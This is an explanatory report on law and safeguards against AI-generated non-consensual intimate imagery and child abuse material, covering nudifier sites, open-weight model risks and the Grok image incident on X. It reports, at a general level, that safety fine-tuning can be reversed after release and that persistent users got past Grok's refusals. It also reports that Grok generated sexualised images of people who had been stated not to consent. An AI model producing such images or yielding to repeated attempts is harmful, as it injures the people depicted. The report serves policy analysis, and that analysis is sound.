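# Requiring AI developers to prevent abusive sexual imagery: terms of use, safeguards built into models, and how well they work

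## What developers are being asked to prevent, and where they can act

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written description or an existing photo into a new picture or video. Most people use them for illustration, advertising or fun, but some use them to make fake nudes of classmates, colleagues and celebrities, or sexual abuse material of children. For a long time, the law on such pictures applied mainly to the people who made or shared them. More recently, lawmakers in the European Union, Britain and several US states have also focused on developers, meaning those who train a model or offer a system built on it.

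Whether the law can hold developers responsible for what their users generate, and whether such a duty would work, depends largely on where the model runs. A company can refuse requests to a model it keeps on its own servers. Once it has published a model for download, it never learns what users request from their copies, so the duty could oblige it to prevent something it has no means of preventing.

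### The two kinds of material

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means realistic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means depictions of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, including wholly or partly synthetic ones where the law covers them.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) overlap technically but differ in law. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, compare the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. For images of adults, they explain, the law depends on consent and on whether the picture shows a real, identifiable person. Consent never makes child material lawful, and some laws apply even when the child depicted isn't real.

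This matters for anyone building a safeguard because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so one of two identical pictures can be a lawful commission and the other a crime. Identifiability can also be hard to judge. An edited photo of a real woman necessarily carries her likeness, but it is unclear how closely a wholly generated face has to resemble a real person, and Mai and colleagues found no official guidance that specifies this.

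Legal systems differ on fictional sexual depictions of children. England and Wales treat photorealistic synthetic images as "pseudo-photographs", which fall under the same 1978 Act as real photographs. A separate 2009 Act, with a different threshold, prohibits some cartoons and drawings. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that free-speech law protects wholly synthetic pictures unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child, as Mai and colleagues summarise the ruling. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or other value, which no image classifier can determine from the pixels. The EU has no uniform rule. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that assesses reports of abuse material and works to get it removed, writes in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse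 Material (CSAM)* that some member states still have not made AI-generated abuse imagery illegal.

Countries also differ on which acts they punish. England and Wales criminalise both making and sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent. US federal law covers only sharing, and state laws vary on other acts.

### How much of it there is

Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 between 1 January and 31 October 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025, according to IWF (2025). The trade outlet PublicTechnology gave these ten-month figures as totals for 2024 and 2025. IWF later counted 193 reports for all of 2024 and 491 for all of 2025. The full-year figure for 2024 is lower than the ten-month figure, presumably because the later count includes only reports with realistic imagery.

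One report can contain a single image or hundreds, so the number of items is more informative than the number of reports. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, up 14 percent from 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images, going by IWF's two-year total, fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, about 40 percent more than in all of 2025.

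None of this measures how much material people produce. IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look, and AI-generated pictures made up only about 1 percent of the abuse images it recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. British children can also report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first six months of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made without AI.

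### How an image model works

Most of today's image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer gathers captioned pictures, often billions of them, mostly from the web. Software adds random noise to each picture, and the model uses the caption to help predict what to remove to get the picture back. After each attempt, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model.

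To generate a picture, the model runs the same process starting from pure noise. The user types a request, or prompt, and one component converts it into numbers. The main network then removes the noise a little at a time, steering each step towards the prompt, until a picture emerges. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes this as matching pieces of the prompt to visual concepts, such as shapes, colours and textures, that the model has learned from its training pictures. Fresh noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

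Because the model works with concepts, it can produce images of things that appear nowhere in its training data. This ability is most of its appeal, but it also means that deleting abuse images from the training set is not enough. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, showed this with two harmless concepts. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in eyeglasses, with no picture showing both. Once the training data passed a certain size, the models could still produce blonde people wearing eyeglasses. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary photos of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two without having been trained on any abuse images.

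Hair colour and eyeglasses are easy attributes to combine, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but gives little evidence of how readily a given commercial model would produce the harmful combination. The researchers had to use a stand-in because deliberately generating the harmful imagery is a crime in the United States, even for a safety study.

### Where a developer can act

Developers can act earliest on the training data. They can skip websites known to host abuse material, compare pictures with hashes (digital fingerprints) of material that hotlines have already identified, and run classifiers to look for the rest. Not all of them do, and LAION-5B, a widely used public dataset of some five billion captioned images, turned out to contain links to abuse material before its publishers cleaned it up. Because models combine concepts, the child-safety organisations Thorn and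 All Tech Is Human also recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Filtering out pictures of children also removes a great many innocent ones, which somewhat limits what the model can draw.

After training a model, developers can fine-tune it for safety, which means training it further on a small set of examples to try to make it refuse unwanted requests or lose the ability to fulfil them. To find out what needs fixing, they use red teaming, in which testers try to make the model produce unwanted output before release. The law also hinders this testing. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test with substitute concepts and others avoid testing for child abuse imagery altogether.

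Runtime filters work while the system is in use, checking the prompt before the model runs, the finished picture before the user receives it, or both. No filter is perfect, so a user who keeps trying may eventually get through. If each attempt has a chance *r* of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, use the same formula to express how hard a model is to misuse. By this formula, a filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 will fail at least once in 100 tries about 63 percent of the time. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing roughly how many tries a determined user gets, as well as the percentage of requests it blocks.

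Developers can also limit access and features. They choose who may open an account, whether users may upload photos for editing, whether the system produces nudity at all and whether customers may fine-tune the model. These limits are blunt, but unlike more sophisticated filters, they don't depend on knowing whether the person shown consented. If a service refuses to undress anyone in an uploaded photo, its developer doesn't have to check whether that person agreed. The limits also restrict legitimate uses, which is presumably why companies hesitate to adopt them.

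Terms of use, the contract or licence conditions that set out what users may do, do not prevent abuse on their own. They give the developer grounds to close an account or go to court. The developer must first know about the breach, so enforcement depends on monitoring, which means keeping records of requests, spotting people who keep trying, and banning them. Monitoring also helps the filters, because a ban after three suspicious attempts limits how many times a user can try to get past them. In the United States, platforms that become aware of child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse for such reports.

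### What is left once the weights are public

Developers can use all of those measures on a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's service. Their options are very different for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Applies to every user | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can put back what the filter took out |
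| Safety fine-tuning | Applies to every user | Further fine-tuning easily reverses it |
| Runtime filters | Check every request and picture | Run only if the user leaves them in place |
| Limits on access and features | The developer can tighten them at any time | End with the download |
| Terms of use | The developer can close accounts | Still bind on paper; the developer rarely learns of a breach |
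| Monitoring and banning | Possible | Impossible, apart from indirect signs |

The indirect signs include download counts and altered versions of the model that people post publicly. Mai and colleagues point out that users can falsify much of this evidence, and that it disappears when models move to private channels. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which records who took the model but does not affect what they do with it. An invisible watermark in the output may help police trace a picture to a model, though studies disagree on whether fine-tuning removes the watermark.

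Training-data filtering is the only safeguard that meaningfully survives a model's release, and researchers disagree about how much it helps. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite work in which careful data curation made models harder to tamper with, but they concede that a determined user can still undo it. Creţu and colleagues conclude from their own experiment that current methods of filtering children out of training data give open-weight models no protection. They suggest judging success by whether altering a released model to produce forbidden content takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Existing methods of alteration take far less. Developers also cannot recall a released model, so older models with weaker safeguards stay in circulation.

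Hosting a model gives the operator the power to refuse requests, but some operators don't want to. Anyone can put an open-weight model behind a website and become the host. A nudifier, a service that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image, may have full control over every request, but it exists to produce these images.

### Four kinds of legal duty

Laws in this area place the burden in four different ways, and the choice decides which safeguards a developer has a reason to build.

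A ban on the outcome makes the developer or operator responsible if the system produces the forbidden image, whatever precautions they took. Minnesota's law comes closest to this. Under this law, the owner or operator of a website, app or similar tool may not let people use it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person, except where the result depends on the user's own substantial skill. The law applies because of what the service does. Some other bans on tools are narrower because they depend on the purpose the tool was made for. Texas prohibits AI systems developed with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse material, and the new offence in England and Wales covers image generators made for that purpose, so neither covers a general-purpose model that merely could produce it. A strict outcome ban is hardest on publishers of open-weight models, who may be able to comply only by keeping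 the weights private.

Under a duty to take reasonable measures, a company that made a proper effort is not liable merely because somebody got past its safeguards. The EU has taken this approach for general-purpose systems. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the political deal of May 2026 covered systems made for producing the material and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). Liability then depends largely on what "reasonable" means, especially for a developer whose safeguards users can remove.

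Britain has chosen to permit developers to test whether their models can make child abuse images, rather than require them to. A developer who runs such a test risks committing an offence if the model produces the images, as PublicTechnology explains. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a defence for organisations that the government authorises, but it is not yet in operation. Companies remain free not to test, and IWF wants the government to make evaluation and safeguards before release mandatory. The United States neither requires testing nor provides an equivalent defence, so American developers have to secure their models against something they are not allowed to check for.

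The last arrangement leaves liability with the user alone. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who distribute intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require developers to prevent the images from being made. By the time the Act applies, someone has already shared the image, and prosecutors still have to identify that person. Where the law goes no further, the developer's own terms of use set the rules on what people may generate.

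## Nudifier websites and the limits of terms of use

### A promise between the user and the operator

Image services commonly have terms of use that forbid making sexual pictures of people who have not consented. These terms are a contract between the user and the operator, so the person in the picture usually cannot enforce them. If the operator does nothing, that person has to rely on other remedies, such as a privacy claim or a complaint to the police.

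A company can also use its terms against the person depicted. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in New York over sexual images of her that, she says, its chatbot Grok made without her consent. xAI then sued her in Texas for breach of contract and asked for money. St. Clair was a user herself, and the user agreement requires customers to bring their lawsuits in Texas, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. She replied that the terms didn't apply because she was suing over pictures of her, not her own use of the platform, according to Fortune (2026). In June a federal court in New York enforced the Texas clause. St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms, the trade site PPC Land reported. In August xAI was still asking the Texas court to let its suit proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

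Other people have never agreed to any terms of use. Four people are suing xAI in California under pseudonyms, and one of them alleges that her father used Grok to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual images. The other three had accounts on the social network X, but she is not alleged to be a user, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI tried to move this case to Texas too, arguing that the three X users had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. The judge refused, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

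Terms of use sometimes do not bind even the user. In August 2026 another federal judge in California, Beth Labson Freeman, held that Grok's terms did not bind Austin Skaggs, who had sued over privacy. The sign-up page mentioned the terms in small grey type at the bottom of a black screen, well away from the buttons. The judge rejected xAI's claim that this was a prominent banner. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that a second judge in the same district reached the same conclusion in October, in a dispute over subscription renewals.

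Both rulings concern where and how customers may sue, but a user accused of making forbidden images could try the same defence. Companies can largely avoid the problem by making users tick a box before they sign up. They can also close an account whether or not a court would enforce the contract, because they run the servers.

### What it takes to enforce the rule

To enforce its terms of use, an operator has to detect a violation and identify who committed it. To sue, it also needs a defendant within a court's jurisdiction and a remedy worth the legal fees.

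Breaches are hard to notice because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. An operator can recognise a request to undress someone, but if it allows such requests with that person's consent, it also has to work out whether they consented. It could ask the user for proof. Without proof, it will usually learn of a breach only when a victim complains, and many victims don't know which service made the picture.

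Finding the user can be just as hard. An account may be linked only to an email address, and users can give false names. Even an identified user may live in a country whose courts will not enforce an American or European judgment. Damages are also a problem, because contract law generally compensates the operator for its own losses, which are mostly legal costs and bad publicity. The person in the picture suffers most of the harm but is not a party to the contract.

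A nudifier that enforced its terms of use would also have to turn away paying customers. People who promote these tools show little interest in consent. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of how people promote and discuss nudifiers online, found the word "consent" in only one of 3,683 samples.

The same study includes a case where a nudifier did use its terms to impose a rule on users, when its own money was at stake. In October 2025, one popular service added a clause that let it end its rewards schemes and remove credits from users' accounts. Promoters on Reddit had mentioned this service more than any other, but mentions then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. The timing suggests that the clause caused the drop, though the researchers did not test other explanations.

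### Ten nudifiers on the day the EU ban began

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026. That morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* by Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) in Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The traffic-measurement firm Similarweb estimates that the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

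The sites' main safeguard appeared to be a tick-box or pop-up warning that asked users to confirm that they had consent. This tells the operator something only if people without consent are less likely to tick the box than people with it. Suppose that a share *c* of users have consent and all of them tick, while a share *t* of the others tick anyway. The share of accepted photos that really come with consent is then

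*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*t*).

If everybody ticks the box, *t* is 1 and the result is *c*, so the operator has learned nothing. If, for illustration, one user in ten has consent and the box deters half of those without it, the box would prevent half of the abuse, but about 82 percent of the accepted photos would still come from users without consent. EU law requires the explicit consent of the person depicted, but only the person who uploads the photo ticks the box.

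The reporters tested ten of the sites for other safeguards, using a photorealistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

The picture showed no real person whose consent was needed, so the test doesn't prove that any of these sites would have accepted a real woman's photo without her consent. A site might, for example, compare uploads with photos of celebrities, or recognise AI-generated faces and treat them more leniently.

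The test does make it unlikely that the sites had certain safeguards. A site that refused to undress anyone would have refused this picture. So would a site that required proof from the person shown, such as a live selfie, unless it recognised the picture as artificial. The six sites that showed a nude result evidently did not ask for such proof. The other four may have had a check after payment.

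A more conclusive test would need a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for tests using photos that volunteers have donated for this purpose. The tester could then withhold proof of consent and see whether the site asked for it. Alternatively, he proposes giving regulators a full view of how nudifiers process uploaded photos. Without either measure, outsiders have no good way to check a site's claim that it has safeguards.

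### When developers go to court

Large companies that host their own models have more reason to enforce their rules. They have other products to protect, and abusive images bring them bad publicity and legal trouble.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the group broke into customers' accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's, and resold the access. Some buyers used it to make intimate images of celebrities without their consent.

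Microsoft's terms of use prohibit this, but the company did not sue for breach of contract. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on federal laws on computer misuse, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and on Virginia's rules on trespass and interference with other people's contracts. The defendants allegedly got in with stolen credentials, so they had presumably never agreed to the terms as customers. A company suing such intruders needs laws that apply even to people who never agreed to its terms.

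By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida, but kept their names private to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the company said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

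Members of the group reacted by blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft took this as a sign of deterrence. The lawsuit clearly alarmed some members, but Microsoft gives no figures on whether they or their customers made fewer images afterwards. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later overview of such cases, Microsoft says it seized the domains through which the group sold access and cut off its revenue. The entry on this case mentions no damages, arrests or convictions, although some other entries mention arrests or prison sentences.

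xAI has sued a user for breach of its terms. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, identifies the defendant as a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI filed the case against the man, Terry Harwood, in Texas in July 2026. It alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and used Grok to make child sexual abuse material from ordinary photos, even though Grok had at first refused. The company wants damages and a permanent ban. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. Harwood had not responded publicly when the article appeared.

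Harwood was unusually easy to sue because he lived in the United States and the police had already arrested him. A civil judgment would add little to the criminal penalties he faces if convicted, and someone who is not deterred by the threat of prison is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. The suit may be more useful to xAI. The Next Web points out that it blames a user at a time when people in several countries are trying to hold the company responsible for Grok's images. The suit also confirms, by xAI's own account, that a persistent user could get past Grok's safeguards.

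xAI enforces its rules mostly outside court. According to its complaint, it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which led to close to 250 arrests in 2026. The figures come from xAI, in a lawsuit that it chose to bring, and they leave out how many users it failed to catch. Still, suspending accounts and reporting users to the authorities evidently affects far more people than suing them.

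### What terms of use are good for

The most practical benefit of terms of use is that they give an operator clear grounds for banning a user. The operator can remove a paying customer within minutes without proving a crime, and the customer has little basis for demanding a refund. But the operator has to want to enforce the terms, and a banned user can return under another name, as Harwood allegedly did.

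Terms of use can also warn users that they may be breaking the law. Some users may not realise that making a fake nude of a classmate can be a crime, and a plain warning just before they upload the photo might stop them. A link in grey type at the bottom of a sign-up page is much less likely to do so. The nudifiers' tick-boxes are better designed for this purpose than Grok's sign-up page, although Indicator did not measure how many users the tick-boxes deterred.

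Tick-boxes can also provide evidence of intent. A man who has confirmed that he had a woman's consent will find it hard to claim in court that he never considered the question. That could help where the prosecution has to prove what he knew. But the operator must have kept a record and be willing to hand it over, and an anonymous website abroad has little reason to do either.

The operator can also cite the rule in its defense when accused of enabling abuse. xAI argued similarly when it asked a court to block Minnesota's ban on nudification. FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* reports that the company said it already prohibits such images and has sued users who make them, but the judge left the law in force. The argument is somewhat persuasive from a company that suspends thousands of accounts, but a nudifier that checks nothing uses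 the rule mainly to shift blame to its customers.

### Cutting off the suppliers

Nudifier websites use larger companies' services for hosting, advertising, payments and user sign-in, and those companies can set their own terms. These terms are much easier to enforce. Nudifiers advertise what they do, so a supplier can easily notice them, and it can withdraw its service without identifying the owner or going to court.

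In July 2025 Lakatos and Mantzarlis published an audit of 85 nudifier websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Some accepted card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, directly or through an intermediary. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on the technologies behind abusive sexual imagery, cites an Indicator estimate that the nudifier business is worth more than $36 million.

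The suppliers have been slow to act. In late 2025 Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifying tools that Meta had run on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Search engines also bring in visitors. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found such tools easy to reach through Google and Bing. In December 2026, almost a year and a half after the audit, the leading nudifiers still relied on Cloudflare and Google, and Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them.

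The audience for these sites also shows no sign of shrinking. The ten leading sites that Indicator tracked in October 2025 had just over 10 million visits that month, and the top ten a year later had more than 38 million. The two lists may contain different sites, so these figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

When a supplier does withdraw its service, a site can close suddenly. The operators of one of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes shut it down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked weekly activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. It used trends in other kinds of pornography on the same forums to estimate how much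 deepfake activity there would have been without these events.

Activity on all three forums stayed at or above the estimate, and the increases lasted. The researchers conclude that people moved elsewhere rather than stopping. Two of the forums were already larger alternatives, with more than 10,000 contributors each in the relevant categories, compared with 1,880 on the site that closed.

The study is limited as evidence on supplier pressure. The closure and the vote came so close together that the researchers treat them as one event, and on one forum the increase began before either. The study also covers places where people share and request pictures, and a nudifier may be harder to replace because it needs computing power and a way to charge customers. Finally, the study covers only a single case of one supplier dropping one site. If the large hosting, sign-in and payment companies all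 refused nudifiers as a class, operators would find it harder to move, but nobody has tried this on a large enough scale to test it.

Even then, operators would have some alternatives. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which websites that lost their payment companies or advertisers switched to cryptocurrency or less reputable advertising networks. Many nudifiers also pay people to bring in customers through referral links, and pressure on Meta or Google may not affect these referrals. One nudifier claims its referral scheme has generated $2.6 million for its partners, but Graphika could not verify the figure in *Don't Look at This Photograph*. Reddit mentions of one service dropped after it gained the right to withdraw rewards, which suggests that many promoters would stop if nobody paid them.

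The developer of the underlying model may have the least influence. At least two of the sites in Indicator's test send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the sites run their own copies, Alibaba cannot switch those copies off, whatever its licence prohibits. The sites would still need servers, so the companies that rent out the servers could stop them.

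## Grok on X: a hosted image tool that produced sexualised images at scale

Grok's developer, xAI, also owns the social network X, so it could use every safeguard available to the developer of a hosted model and also delete images posted there. Around New Year 2026, Grok posted more than four million images on X in nine days. Between two-fifths and two-thirds of them were sexualised, depending on who counted and how. X then changed the product twice within a week. Sexualised images became much rarer on Grok's public account, but Grok's app and website continued to produce them.

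### How it began

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people make adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, starts its timeline with this launch. Grok also has a public account on X. Users could mention it in a reply to someone else's photo and ask it to change the image, and the new version would appear publicly under the original post. Over the following months, more and more users asked it to undress people.

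On 28 December Grok's X account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. The chatbot writes the account's posts, so the apology is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or had decided.

At about the same time, Elon Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any image posted on the site with one click. Its use rose sharply on 29 December, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

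Many users asked Grok to show women and children undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, but others seemed to be ordinary X users, who could find the resulting image under their own photo. On 5 January, one woman publicly demanded that a picture of her be deleted.

X benefited from the traffic, at least briefly. On 6 January its head of product said engagement was the highest in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and other events may have contributed.

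### What the rules said

X already had rules against much of this. According to the company's own risk reports, as summarised by AI Forensics, these rules applied to AI-generated pictures as they did to other posts. When X announced new restrictions in mid-January, it said it would "continue to have zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which committed it to identifying risks including CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery.

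These commitments were open to interpretation. A ban on non-consensual nudity doesn't clearly cover a picture of a stranger in a bikini, and "unwanted sexual content" covers it only if X's staff read the phrase that way. xAI also stated in its terms that users "own and are responsible for" what Grok makes for them.

The company's early replies took the same position. On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a more apologetic post from the Grok account, which admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes.

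The warning evidently did not stop users from making these images, and the volume fell only after X restricted the feature on 8 January. A threat of suspension or prosecution works only if users believe it, and people were making hundreds of thousands of these images publicly, under their own accounts.

### Counting the images

Three groups measured the content independently. AI Forensics was the first, collecting 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users (Bouchaud 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, published their estimates on 22 January.

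| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, drawn at random from 4.6 million |
| Classification | Google's Gemini model; 100 images checked by hand | Two AI models; a selection checked by hand | An AI tool; possible images of children checked by hand |
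| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Photorealistic people in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Apparent minors | 2% appeared 18 or younger, in any clothing; 30 images showed young women or girls in minimal attire | Not reported | 101 sexualised images (0.5%) |

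The results agree more closely than their headline percentages suggest. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43 percent of all images, close to the New York Times figure of 41 percent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a wider definition that includes men, children and people in sexual poses regardless of clothing.

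Chance in drawing the sample hardly affects the Center's main figure. With 20,000 random images, a share of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way. Mistakes by the classifier matter far more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95 percent for its tool. If *P* is the share of flagged images that really are sexualised and *R* is the share of sexualised images that the tool flags, then

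F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A tool could score 95 percent if it never flagged an innocent picture but missed almost a tenth of the sexualised ones, or if it caught every sexualised picture but almost a tenth of those it flagged were innocent. The true share of sexualised images could therefore be anywhere from about 59 to 72 percent. Even 59 percent would mean about 2.7 million sexualised images in eleven days.

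The Center estimated that Grok produced 23,338 sexualised images of children, scaling up from 101 images. Because 101 is a small number, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the Center may also have misjudged some ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 CSAM images were generated, which goes further than the evidence. The Center counted sexualised images, including children in swimwear, and took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. Some of the images were probably illegal, but the estimate can't show how many.

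Bouchaud gives no margin of error. The usual formula wouldn't help much, because it assumes a random sample and Bouchaud doesn't claim to have one. Checking 100 images by hand can also miss an error of several percentage points.

None of the three studies measured consent. The Center did not see the users' requests or the original photos, so its count of three million images includes wholly invented people, users who wanted a picture of themselves, and photos that were already sexual. Indirect evidence that many of the people shown had not agreed comes from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok that Bouchaud also collected. About 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them under another person's post. But the sample covers all uses of the account, and only about a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

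Other early counts were much lower than the Center's average of 190 sexualised images a minute. Indicator reported that the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks counted only the images it observed and judged non-consensual, and called its figure conservative.

Grok far surpassed the well-known deepfake website that closed in 2025 in volume and reach. That site hosted 43,000 videos at its peak, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. Grok's pictures were not necessarily more explicit, though, because many showed people in swimwear, while the site's videos were sexual.

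### What each restriction changed

X first restricted image generation through Grok on 8 January, or 9 January by some accounts, by limiting it on the site to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but Futurism noted at the time that paying users could still undress people in images. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22 percent to virtually all of them, which led AI Forensics to complain that X had monetised the feature instead of removing it.

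On 14 January X went further and said it would no longer let anyone, paying or not, use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also introduced limits in countries where such images are illegal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

When AI Forensics took another sample on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10 percent. X may have switched on its new filters before announcing them, or paying users may have asked for different kinds of images.

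These figures allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. If paying users had carried on at their old pace, the first restriction would have left 22 percent of the images. If the sexualised share of those then fell from 50 to 10 percent, the public account would have been producing

0.22 × (0.10 / 0.50) = 0.044,

or less than 5 percent as many sexualised images as before. The novelty was probably wearing off by then too, and some users may have paid to keep access, so X's measures don't necessarily account for exactly that reduction. Still, a fall of this size within a week is hard to explain without them.

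A developer that hosts its model can evidently cut misuse very quickly once it decides to. Requiring payment takes no new technology, so X could have done it days earlier, before most of the images were made. The written rules were in place throughout and did not prevent the images.

The cut applied mainly to Grok's public posts. On 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that the account had mostly stopped producing bikini pictures of women on request, though it still put them in other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation had already found that people had used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Some users who lost access on X may have moved to the app or website, which the samples from X would not show.

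A reporter from The Verge uploaded photos of himself after the January changes and found that Grok readily undressed him, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. He didn't have to pay, and on the website he didn't need an account. He presumably consented to the use of his own photos, but nothing in Engadget's account suggests that Grok checked for consent.

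In a February test, nine reporters told Grok that the people in the photos did not consent, which is information a filter normally lacks. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that Grok still sometimes made sexualised images of them. According to The Independent, it did so even after reporters said that the photos showed victims of abuse.

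The reporters tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused, dev.ua reported. The refusals suggest that a general-purpose chatbot could have blocked such requests at the time, though a handful of trials can't show how often those systems fail.

xAI answered Reuters with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies." It had not responded to the New York Times in January either.

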